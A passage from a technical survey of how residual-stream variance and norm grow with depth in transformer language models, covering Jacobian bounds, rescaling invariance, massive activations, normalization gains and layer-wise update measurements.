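De and Smith (2020) found the same $1/\sqrt N$ factor in networks with batch normalization, which normalizes across a batch of examples. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, they report that at initialization it shrinks each block's contribution relative to the skip connection by a factor of order the square root of the depth. The blocks therefore begin close to the identity function, which De and Smith consider the reason such deep networks can be trained.

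Figliolia and Millidge provide similar evidence for transformers. In their architecture, a learned number $\alpha_l$ sets the largest relative update size of layer $l$, so all layers could start with the same limit. They tried starting values of $1/l^p$ and got the best results with $p=0.5$, which matches the decline that uncorrelated updates produce on their own. Training could then change each $\alpha_l$, so the result applies only to the starting values.

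### The Jacobian argument

Sun and colleagues argue from derivatives instead of update sizes. The Jacobian of a sublayer is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in the incoming stream changes the outgoing one. A pre-norm sublayer computes $y = h + f(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, where $f$ is attention or the MLP, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}$$

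The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, which passes every change on as it is. The second term describes the route through the sublayer, and its last factor depends on the length of the stream. For RMSNorm with a gain of 1, *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives that factor as

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{S}\left(I-\frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $S$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$. The bracket removes any change that lies along the stream, as the geometry of the normalized copy requires. Division by $S$ shrinks the rest, so if the stream is ten times longer, the same small change has a tenth of the effect on what the sublayer reads.

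LayerNorm behaves in the same way. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, prove that its Jacobian can stretch a vector by at most the largest absolute gain divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its input. The sublayer's Jacobian thus differs from the identity by at most

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}-I\right\rVert \le \frac{g}{\sigma}\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}\right\rVert$$

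where $g$ is the largest absolute gain and the double bars stand for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the gain and the sensitivity of $f$ stay the same from layer to layer, the difference shrinks as $1/\sigma$. In a post-norm model, the normalization acts on the skip connection too, so a large variance shrinks the whole signal and not just the sublayer's part of it.

A Jacobian close to the identity means that a layer's update changes little when its input changes slightly, but the update itself can still be large. For example, a layer that adds the same fixed vector to every stream has exactly the identity as its Jacobian, however long the vector is. A long stream also does not directly prevent a layer from learning. The derivative of the layer's update with respect to its weights depends on the normalized copy of the stream, which has the same length regardless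 of the stream's length. The final normalization divides the gradient by the length of the final stream, but it does so equally for all layers.

### Theorem 3.3 of Sun and colleagues

To get from one sublayer to the whole model, Sun and colleagues multiply the bounds. If attention contributes a factor of at most $1+a/\sigma_l$ and the MLP one of at most $1+b/\sigma_l$, layer $l$ contributes their product. With $A=a+b$ and $B=ab$, this gives their Theorem 3.3:

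$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_1}\right\rVert \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on the width, the number of attention heads, the sequence length and the standard deviation of the weights. Sun and colleagues assume that all weights have the same standard deviation, and they treat $A$ and $B$ as constants. According to the theorem, the bound converges to a constant if the variance grows exponentially, and it grows in proportion to $L$ if the variance grows linearly. They conclude from the exponential case that very deep layers act almost as identity maps, and they recommend slower growth, such as linear, so that more layers contribute usefully.

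The proof of the linear case mistakenly uses the variance $l$ in place of the standard deviation $\sqrt l$. The corrected bound grows roughly as $\exp(2A\sqrt L)$, faster than any power of $L$. The same mistake in the exponential case changes only the constant. The table gives the corrected bounds, with values for $A=1$ and $B=0$.

| Variance of the stream entering layer $l$ | Growth of the bound with depth | Bound for 64 layers |
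|---|---|---|
| $e^l$ | Converges to a constant | 3.7 |
| $l^2$ | As $L^A$ | 64 |
| $l$ | Roughly as $\exp(2A\sqrt L)$ | About 310,000 |

These are worst cases, which a model would reach only if every layer stretched the same direction as much as possible. But the comparison between rows still holds. As long as $A$ and $B$ stay constant, the faster the variance grows, the less the late layers can add to the derivative.

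That condition rules out the first row. Constant $A$ and $B$ require weights and gains of the same size at every layer, and a model with such weights writes updates of bounded length, so its variance grows at most quadratically. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) bounds the update length of each pre-norm sublayer separately, and these bounds may differ. If they rise with depth, variance can grow exponentially, but $A$ and $B$ then generally rise too. For example, multiplying a sublayer's output matrix by ten makes its update ten times longer and the sublayer ten times more sensitive to its input. When updates grow as fast as the stream in this way, $A/\sigma_l$ stays constant and the layers do not approach the identity. The exception is a layer that lengthens its update only by adding a larger fixed vector, which leaves its sensitivity unchanged.

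Constant $A$ and $B$ are consistent with quadratic variance growth (the second row) or slower growth. With quadratic variance, layer $l$ differs from the identity by at most about $A/l$, so late layers weaken gradually. The second half of the model multiplies the bound by $2^A$ whether the model has 32 layers or 512. By contrast, under exponential growth the second half of a deep model would add almost nothing.

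In trained models, gains often rise with depth, so $A$ and $B$ need not be constant. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the non-identity part of the layer Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 of the size of the whole, so the Jacobian does not collapse to the identity.

### The rescaling argument

All the quantities that matter so far are ratios. In a pre-norm model one can go further and change the variance to any value without changing what the model does. Multiply the embedding and every update by the same positive number $c$:

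1. The first sublayer receives the stream $c\,h_1$ instead of $h_1$. Normalization removes the factor, so the sublayer computes the same output $u_1$ as before.
2. The model adds $c\,u_1$, and the stream becomes $c\,(h_1+u_1)$, which is $c$ times the old one.
3. The same happens at every later sublayer, so the last one leaves a stream that is $c$ times the original.
4. The final normalization removes $c$, and the predictions are identical.

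The residual variance is now $c^2$ times as large at every layer. With $c=10$ it rises a hundredfold, while every relative update size and every angle stays the same. Removing a layer, swapping two layers or replacing one with an equivalent linear map also has exactly the same effect on the predictions as before. The absolute variance therefore cannot measure redundancy by itself. Relative update sizes can at least bear on it, because the rescaling leaves them unchanged. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator of the normalization, which makes the equality very slightly inexact.)

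*FPTQuant* (2025) uses this freedom in a method for quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The method rescales the residual stream and the sublayer outputs to suppress outliers. It does not need to undo the scaling at the end, because an RMSNorm precedes the output matrix.

A more general rewriting removes the growth as well as the level. *u-μP* (2024) considers models in which a fixed number multiplies the embedding and each update, and proves that every such pre-norm model has an equivalent whose stream keeps a constant scale. In the equivalent model, a factor below 1 multiplies the stream at each sublayer before the update arrives. If all the original multipliers are 1, sublayer $l$ computes

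$$\hat h_{l+1}=\sqrt{\tfrac{l}{l+1}}\;\hat h_l+\frac{1}{\sqrt{l+1}}\;f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

If the updates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the original stream has a variance of 65 after 64 sublayers, while the rewritten stream's variance stays at 1. Both give the same predictions, and in both, the update at sublayer $l$ has $1/\sqrt l$ times the standard deviation of the stream. The proof does not require the updates to be uncorrelated or to have variance 1.

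The same reasoning connects post-norm with exponential growth. In a post-norm model that uses RMSNorm with gains of 1, one can skip normalizing the stream after each addition and instead multiply each update by the stream's root mean square. The stream then points in the same direction as before at every layer, but its norm can grow exponentially. Figliolia and Millidge began with this design and found it unstable. Since proportional updates dilute the early contributions, the equivalence may also help explain why Sun and colleagues found the early layers of post-norm models dispensable.

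Scaling the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged only if the embedding and every update are scaled by the same factor. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that rescaling the matrices upstream of a layer, or the weights of that layer alone, changes the size of the update relative to the stream, and therefore the function. Suppose a model has an embedding of variance 1 and 64 uncorrelated updates, each also of variance 1. Raising the embedding's variance to 100 gives a final variance of 164 and makes the first update a tenth as long as the stream. Scaling the whole original model by $c\approx1.59$ gives the same final variance, but the first update is still as long as the stream. Two models with equal final variance can therefore differ tenfold in how much their first layer changes the stream.

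The rescaled model makes the same predictions as the original, but the two may not train alike. Rescaling by $c$ makes the matrices that write to the stream $c$ times larger and their gradients $c$ times smaller. *Transforming Rank* analyzes a similar exchange between the scale of a sublayer's weights and a fixed multiplier on its output, and concludes that one must also adjust the optimizer's settings, including weight decay and gradient clipping, to keep training the same. With unchanged settings, the rescaled model would learn differently starting at the first step, so a larger variance can accompany better or worse training even when it doesn't change the model's initial function.

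## Variance and norm measured in trained models

Rescaling can give a pre-norm model any absolute variance, so researchers look at how the variance or norm changes from layer to layer. They run a trained model on a set of texts, record each token's residual stream vector after every layer, compute its variance or norm, and average over tokens and texts. Choices at each step can change the shape of the resulting curve of variance or norm against depth.

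### Choices that change the curve

The streams of all tokens at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. Residual variance is the variance within a row. The variance within a column measures how much the tokens differ in one dimension. If every token had the stream $(100,-100,100,-100)$, the variance across dimensions would be 10,000 and the variance across tokens would be zero. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where a few very large entries can dominate the norm but add little variance between inputs because they stay roughly constant.

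Measuring variance only at the last layer cannot show whether it grows steadily with depth. Muhtar and colleagues use the last layer for their main comparisons, though they also plot every layer for some models. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the first and last layers change the norm a lot and rotate the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers change the norm little. Two models could therefore differ in last-layer variance mainly because their final layers behave differently.

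Analysis software can also affect the result. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, by default rewrites a model's weights so that the entries of the stream average zero and the gains become part of the weight matrices that follow them. These changes preserve the predictions and the variance but can shrink the norm. They also make it impossible to tell whether a sublayer amplifies its input through its gain or its weights.

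### The first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every text that starts with that token. In many models, the norm of this stream also becomes extremely large within a few layers. Gahtan and colleagues compared it with the norm of the other tokens in 16 models. The last column of the table shows how the peak ratio would affect the average variance of a 1,000-token text if all the other tokens had equal variance.

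| Model | Peak ratio of norms | Layer of the peak | Average variance, as a multiple of an ordinary token's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 2 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 203 | 2 | 42 |
| Pythia 410M | 42 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4 | 7 | 1.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 |

The spike develops during training. In a randomly initialized Gemma 3 4B, the first token's norm was no larger than those of the other tokens. Gahtan and colleagues also briefly trained small Gemma 3 models and found a peak ratio of 1.5. When they removed the normalization that Gemma 3 applies to each sublayer's output, the ratio rose to 5.5. Output normalization may help explain why the ratio is so low in OLMo 2, which also uses it, but Qwen3.5 has a low ratio without it.

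A first token with a long vector can reverse a result. Gahtan and colleagues compared their measure of distinct states with the value that unrelated updates of equal size would give. Fifteen of the 16 models fell below this reference, but Gemma 3 12B was 17 percent above it. After they scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, Gemma 3 12B was 34 percent below the reference.

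### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced such spikes to a few individual entries. They call an entry a *massive activation* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive entries appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or line break.

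In Llama 2 7B, these entries appeared all at once in layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found the same plateau in the norm of the affected token in Qwen3 4B, which has no special start-of-text token.

The effect of massive activations on the average variance across tokens depends on the length of the text. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations, and its two entries of 1,264 and 781 give it a variance of about 431. An ordinary token has a variance of roughly 0.35, if its entries follow a normal distribution with the median magnitude that Sun, Chen and colleagues report. The average is then about 4.7 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.46 for one of 4,096. The plateau can also hide growth in the variance of ordinary tokens. If that variance rose tenfold over the middle layers, the average over 100 tokens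 would rise only 1.7-fold.

Massive activations at the first token complicate a comparison by Muhtar and colleagues, who trained a 16-layer model with scaled initialization on sequences of 1,024 tokens and again on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The last-layer variance was about 2,000 with the shorter sequences and 500 with the longer ones. Their formula averages over all tokens, including the first. If the first token dominated the average, and if they measured each model at its training length, the longer sequences alone would explain this fourfold drop. However, massive activations usually shrink in the last few layers, so the first token may have mattered little. Repeating the measurement without it would show how much of the drop it caused.

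Leaving out the first token does not remove all massive activations in Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2, where they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". The median over tokens is a safer summary than the mean because a few extreme tokens barely affect it.

Another kind of outlier, the *outlier feature*, is a dimension with large entries on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these dimensions also carried massive activations. Leaving out tokens does not remove the effect of outlier features, because they also raise the variance of ordinary tokens.

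### Large entries and the gains that read them

Sublayers may read only weakly from the dimensions that contribute most to the variance. Srivastava and Kanan split the gains of Llama 2 7B into blocks of 128 dimensions and found dimensions with gains near zero at every layer, before both attention and the MLP. One of these is dimension 7 of block 11, which is dimension 1415 of the stream (counting from 0) and one of the two that carry massive activations.

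At the first token, this entry makes up much of the vector's norm, so normalization shrinks all the other entries in the normalized copy. The gain then shrinks the entry itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes normalization as turning a token with massive activations into a sparse and nearly constant input vector.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy almost unchanged. The model relies on these activations as constants, so a large part of the measured variance can be essential to the model without containing any information about the text.

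### Growth in different models

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analyzed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B. Gemma 2, the model with the least growth, normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input.

The paper also gives growth rates per layer: 11.1 percent for GPT-2 small, 7.7 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 32.6 percent for Qwen3 8B. These rates do not apply evenly across all the layers of a model. At 11.1 percent per layer, the 12 layers of GPT-2 small would multiply the norm by only 3.5, so some of them must raise it faster. Qwen3 8B would reach a factor of 4.4 in about five of its 36 layers, so either the analysis covers a short stretch of that model or the norm grows much more slowly elsewhere.

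*Intrinsic Structure* also fitted a linear map that predicts one layer's state from the previous one, with the logarithm of the norm as one of its inputs. The fastest-growing component of the map expanded by 13.7, 10.7 and 29.1 percent per layer in the three models, compared with measured rates of 11.1, 7.7 and 32.6 percent. The fitted and measured growth factors per layer agree to within 3 percent, but the differences compound. Over 20 layers, growth of 10.7 percent per layer gives a factor of 7.6, while 7.7 percent gives 4.4.

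Absolute norms vary widely between model families. According to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the first-layer norm is high in StarCoder and Pythia, lowest in OpenLLaMA, and similar across three generations of OLMo. StarCoder and Pythia were also less robust to noise added in proportion to each model's norm, which the paper attributes to the larger absolute amount of noise. That explanation is not sufficient for a pre-norm model, because the rescaling argument also covers noise that is scaled along with the stream.

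Franke and colleagues tracked the norm entering each layer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters over 10 billion tokens of training. They found larger norms in the later layers.

### Steady growth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, interpretability researchers ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and plotted the residual stream norm at every token except the first. The norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, multiplying the norm by about 4.9 and the variance by about 24 overall.

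The norm grew by a factor of 4.9 between layers 5 and 41, but this total does not establish that the growth was exponential. Updates of constant size would give a factor of about 2.9 if they were uncorrelated and 8.2 if they all pointed along the stream, so partly aligned updates of constant size could also give 4.9. With fully aligned updates of constant size, however, the growth rate would fall from 20 percent per layer at layer 5 to 2.5 percent at layer 40. In GPT-2 XL the rate stayed near 4.5 percent throughout, which requires updates that grow with the stream. Measured separately, the attention and MLP outputs both grew at about this rate, although the attention outputs seemed to fall off around layer 30.

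The updates were also correlated with the stream. To raise the stream's norm by 4.5 percent, an uncorrelated update must be about 30 percent as long as the stream, while a perfectly aligned update need only be 4.5 percent as long. The measured updates were too small to produce the growth without some alignment.

The residual stream norm grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2. In most of the other models, it grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In some models from EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that trained Pythia, the norm fell over part of the depth, which surprised the researchers.

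### Where the growth in GPT-2 XL came from

Normalization removes the stream's norm from the sublayers' inputs, so the researchers considered two ways the updates could still grow with it. Later layers might have larger weights or gains, or some property of the stream that survives normalization, such as the number of separate features it contains, might increase with depth and make the outputs larger.

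The norms of the matrices that carry information from attended tokens into a head's output grew at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs, which favors the first explanation. However, random inputs sent through all 25 heads gave a combined output with about five times the norm of the real one, so the match was not exact.

One experiment measured the MLPs' outputs on random inputs of standard size. Such inputs contain no information about depth, so any growth in the outputs from layer to layer must come from the weights. The outputs grew at the observed rate only between layers 30 and 43, and they were much longer than the real outputs. None of the individual weight matrices grew at the expected rate, but the share of active neurons, those with a positive input to their activation function, rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. It rose for random inputs too, so this trend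 also comes from the weights. However, random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real ones, so they imitate real streams poorly.

These tests make it likely that much of the growth in GPT-2 XL is built into its weights. The content of the stream may also contribute, and the researchers said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

### Why later layers might write larger updates

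The researchers favored the explanation that old features are hard to delete and easy to overshadow. To delete a feature, a sublayer must write its exact negative, but the sublayer's input does not include the length of the stream, so it cannot determine how long that negative should be. Writing new features 4.5 percent larger at each layer avoids the problem because old features then make up a shrinking share of later layers' input. At this rate, a feature's relative size halves about every 16 layers, so a feature written at layer 5 has a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41.

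The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models suggest that sublayers can delete at least some of the stream's contents. The researchers suggested that a model could do this by learning to predict the stream's length. Franke and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation that would also fit the measurements, which is that later layers write more just to remain influential.

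The researchers thought weight decay might provide further evidence, since a model that develops large weights despite the penalty probably benefits from them. But developers often exempt normalization gains from weight decay, so a model can enlarge a sublayer's input through the gain without a penalty. TransformerLens, which the researchers used, merges these gains into the weights.

An experiment on GPT-2 XL tested how long features stay useful by letting each sublayer read only what the most recent $k$ layers had written. With a very small $k$, the loss was nearly 9. As $k$ increased, the loss fell towards the unmodified model's 3.14, most steeply between $k=10$ and $k=25$. Later layers therefore still use features from ten or more layers earlier, so any overshadowing is gradual. However, the curve's shape is also partly due to a larger $k$ restricting fewer layers, since layers near the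 start of the model already read everything when $k$ is small.

### Gains that grow and rotate with depth

Srivastava and Kanan examined the gains separately from the weights. They plotted the distribution of the gain's entries for each layer of their 16 models, then used multidimensional scaling to place the gain vectors on a plane while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rose almost steadily from layer to layer, and the gain vectors traced an arc of about 143 degrees. About 99 percent of the dimensions they examined followed one shared curve, while the remaining 1 percent deviated strongly and produced this rotation.

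They interpret the pattern as a code for a layer's position and compare it to rotary position encoding (RoPE), which marks a token's place in the text by rotating parts of its vectors. In their view, the growing norm reflects this code and does not need correcting.

The survey establishes the trend for the gains in front of the MLPs of most of these models, but it also found exceptions:

- Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B showed no clear trend with depth.
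- In Phi-2, the gains rotated but did not clearly grow.
- The gains in front of attention showed no clear trend in any of the pre-norm models.
- In Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, which normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, the trend was stronger in the output gains.

The interpretation of the gains as a position code is an inference. Each layer has its own weights, so it needs no signal marking its position, and no layer takes another layer's gain as input. If later layers raise their gains to match the stream's growing norm, the gains would increase with depth without encoding position. The arc is also weak evidence, because multidimensional scaling often arranges vectors that change gradually along a sequence in an arc, whatever causes the change.

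Srivastava and Kanan also point out that their modified architecture, LayerRoPE, trains better. LayerRoPE scales and rotates shared gains according to the layer's position, so this result suggests that scaling by depth is useful. It does not show that ordinary models use their gains as a position code, because LayerRoPE shrinks what later layers read, whereas the gains of the ordinary pre-norm model grew with depth.

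The gains also seem too small to explain the growth of the norm by themselves. In the ordinary pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gains at the last layer were about twice those at the first. Its MLPs multiply two projections of their input, so doubling the input makes the output at most about four times larger. Where the norm grows by orders of magnitude, the rest must come from accumulation over many layers, larger weight matrices or both.

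### Attention updates, MLP updates and kurtosis

Muhtar and colleagues measured the variance of attention and MLP updates separately in models of 16 and 32 layers, all of width 1,536, over about 1,500 training steps. The variance of the MLP updates grew faster with depth than that of the attention updates. Both grew only moderately, while the variance of the residual stream grew substantially. Muhtar and colleagues suggest that the skip connections may contribute to the growth and may themselves need regularization.

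The residual stream accumulates the variances and covariances of all the updates, while the skip connections add no variance of their own. Suppose the variance of the updates rises evenly from 1 to 2 over 64 sublayers, and the stream starts with a variance of 1. The stream then ends with a variance of about 97 if the updates are uncorrelated, and about 6,200 if they all point in the same direction as the stream. Moderate growth in the updates can therefore explain a large increase in the stream's variance. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the updates grew as fast as the stream. Muhtar and colleagues' models may differ because they were trained for only 1,500 steps, which may be too few for the later layers to develop larger weights.

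They also tested whether outliers cause the growth, using *kurtosis*, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For dimension $j$ with entries $h_{i,j}$ over $n$ tokens and mean $\bar h_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurtosis}_j = \frac{\tfrac1n\sum_i (h_{i,j}-\bar h_j)^4}{\left(\tfrac1n\sum_i (h_{i,j}-\bar h_j)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Muhtar and colleagues averaged kurtosis over all dimensions and found that it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Since the variance is largest in the late layers, they concluded that outlier features do not drive its growth.

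The falling kurtosis suggests that the late growth came from ordinary tokens rather than extreme ones. If a single token out of 4,096 has a huge entry in some dimension, the kurtosis of that dimension is close to 4,096. Once the entries of the ordinary tokens have grown enough, the huge entry stands out less and the kurtosis falls.

A kurtosis near 3 does not rule out dimensions with large values, because the formula compares tokens within a dimension and subtracts that dimension's mean. Suppose one dimension has entries near 100 on every token, with normally distributed deviations of about 1. Its kurtosis is 3, the same as for an ordinary dimension, but in a stream with 1,536 dimensions it adds about 6.5 to the variance across dimensions of every token. A handful of such dimensions could produce much of the growth without affecting the kurtosis. Testing for them would require recomputing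 the variance at each layer without the largest few dimensions and checking whether it still grows.

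## The size and direction of each layer's update

Variance curves show how long the stream becomes, but not what each layer contributes. To measure the contribution, researchers compare every update in an unmodified model with the stream it joins. Two numbers describe the comparison. One is the relative update size, $\rho = \lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. The other is the cosine similarity $c$ between update and stream, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Together they determine how much the update lengthens the stream and the angle $\theta$ through which it turns it:

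$$\frac{\lVert h+u\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}=\sqrt{1+2\rho c+\rho^2}\qquad\qquad \tan\theta=\frac{\rho\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+\rho c}$$

| Relative size $\rho$ | Cosine $c$ | Change in the stream's length | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.5% | 5.7° |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +5.4% | 4.7° |
| 0.3 | 0 | +4.4% | 16.7° |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 0% | 17.3° |

The update in the third row is three times as long as the one in the second and turns the stream more than three times as far, but it lengthens the stream less. The update in the last row would not show up on a curve of the norm.

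### Update size in Llama 3.1 70B

For each layer, Csordás and colleagues computed three ratios, one for the whole layer, one for attention and one for the MLP. With $a_l$ for the attention output and $m_l$ for the MLP output, these are

$$\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}\qquad \frac{\lVert a_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}\qquad \frac{\lVert m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l+a_l\rVert}$$

The ratios were averaged over ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grew quickly with depth, and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. The ratios held fairly steady through the first half of the 80 layers, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

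If the stream grew only by accumulating uncorrelated updates of equal size, the size of each update relative to the stream would fall as $1/\sqrt l$. That decline is steep at the start and almost flat later, with a fall of only about 2.5 percent between layers 39 and 41. The measured curve is flat first and drops later, so the updates must have grown roughly in proportion to the stream in the first half of the layers, but not after that.

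Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages later layers from making up for the stream's growth. That may be part of the explanation, but weight decay also applies to the early layers, and it does not obviously explain a sudden change halfway through the model.

### From erasing to strengthening

The same researchers measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it is added to. They interpreted a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing existing features, and a positive value as strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for some layers, and then tended to be negative through the rest of the first half. It became positive around the middle, at about the depth where the updates shrank.

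The sign of the cosine affects how fast the norm grows. Erasing layers can write sizable updates while adding little to the norm, whereas strengthening layers can add more to it with small updates. At a relative update size of 0.1, the norm grows by 2.5 percent per layer if the cosine is 0.2, compared with 0.5 percent if the cosine is zero. The direction of the updates could therefore explain some of the growth in the second half, even though the updates there are relatively small.

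Csordás and colleagues state two limits to their reading of the cosine:

- Models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. The directions of different features then overlap, and an update can have a nonzero cosine with the stream without erasing or strengthening anything in particular.
- If a layer erases or strengthens old features and writes new ones in the same update, the new ones do not show up in the cosine.

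The second limit matters a lot for the late layers. If an update has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream, its component perpendicular to the stream is 98 percent as long as the full update, so a layer classed as "strengthening" may be writing mostly new content.

*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) splits each layer's update into a part parallel to the residual stream and a part perpendicular to it, and reports the ratio of the first part's length to the second's. The parallel part was substantial at every sampled depth in two Qwen3 models. A ratio of 1 means that the cosine between the update and the stream is 0.71 or −0.71. Because the ratio drops the sign, it cannot show whether the parallel part strengthens or erases what is already in the stream.

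They also removed each part in turn to see which one the model needs. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the parallel part of every attention update lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. Removing the perpendicular part instead raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing it from the MLP updates raised perplexity by millions. This fits the geometry of normalization. Removing the parallel part still lowers accuracy a little, probably because that part affects how far later updates turn the stream. But when He and colleagues trained models from scratch without the parallel part of the attention updates, these scored 0.3 points higher than ordinary models at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 points higher at 2.7 billion.

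### Qwen models

Csordás and colleagues found the same drop near the middle in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the relative size of later updates stayed steadier than in the Llama models, especially in the 14B. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers by this measure, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. The Qwen 3 models also use pre-norm, so pre-norm does not always lead to small late updates. The change in the cosine appeared in all the Llama and Qwen models they tested.

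Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the cosine measurement on 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers. They averaged the cosines of attention, MLP and whole layer, and defined a model's "effective depth" as the point where this average turns from negative to positive. They used three problem sets: HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school math contest). In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and problem set, the average turned positive between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the model. The exception was a 7B math model on GSM8K, at 43 percent.

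The layer where the sign changed did not vary much with problem difficulty. In Qwen2.5-32B, it was layer 43 on HellaSwag and layer 46 on both sets of math problems. In a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning, the sign changed at layers 42, 42 and 46. Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more of their depth for harder problems, and that the number of "ineffective" layers grows with model size.

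The first conclusion is reasonable as far as this measure goes. The sign of a cosine is not enough to support the second, because a layer with a positive cosine can still write an update that is large, mostly new and needed for the answer. The measurements do show that the switch from erasing to strengthening happens at a similar relative depth in small and large models of one family.

### Angular distance

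Sun and colleagues skip the update and compare the stream at one layer with the stream at a later one. For a token whose stream is $h_l$ entering layer $l$ and $h_{l+n}$ entering layer $l+n$, the *angular distance* is

$$d(h_l,h_{l+n})=\frac1\pi\arccos\left(\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

Angular distance is the angle between the two vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees. It is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. An angular distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees. A perpendicular update of relative size 0.1 turns the stream by 5.7 degrees, an angular distance of 0.032.

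Sun and colleagues averaged the distance over 256,000 tokens of web text. The average is less exposed to extreme tokens than residual variance is, since no token's distance can exceed 1, however long its vector. They report the following for three pre-norm models:

- In DeepSeek-7B, the distance falls below 0.2 after the 18th layer.
- In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers are within 0.2 of the layer before.
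- In Llama 2 13B, the distance approaches zero across the last third of the model.

They take small distances as a sign that the layers are redundant. But the threshold of 0.2 is lenient. It corresponds to turning the stream by 36 degrees, which takes a perpendicular update 73 percent as long as the stream. A layer could write an update half as long as the stream and still count as similar to the layer before it. That may be why the layers of Qwen3-8B look redundant on this measure, although Csordás and colleagues found that its late updates keep their relative size fairly well.

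Accumulation also makes late streams similar, even when no layer repeats another. Suppose the stream is the sum of the layers' updates, which all have the same length and are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between the stream after layer $l$ and the stream $n$ layers later is then $\sqrt{l/(l+n)}$. Between layers 18 and 27, this gives an angular distance (the angle divided by $\pi$) of 0.196. From layer 18 onward, any two streams up to nine layers apart would therefore be within 0.2 of each other.

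The result for Llama 2 13B is harder to explain this way. The same calculation gives a distance of about 0.06 between neighboring layers around layer 30, but 0.19 between layers 27 and 40, which span the last third of the model. If the measured distance is near zero even for layers that far apart, the late updates must be smaller relative to the stream than the calculation assumes, or point largely along the stream.

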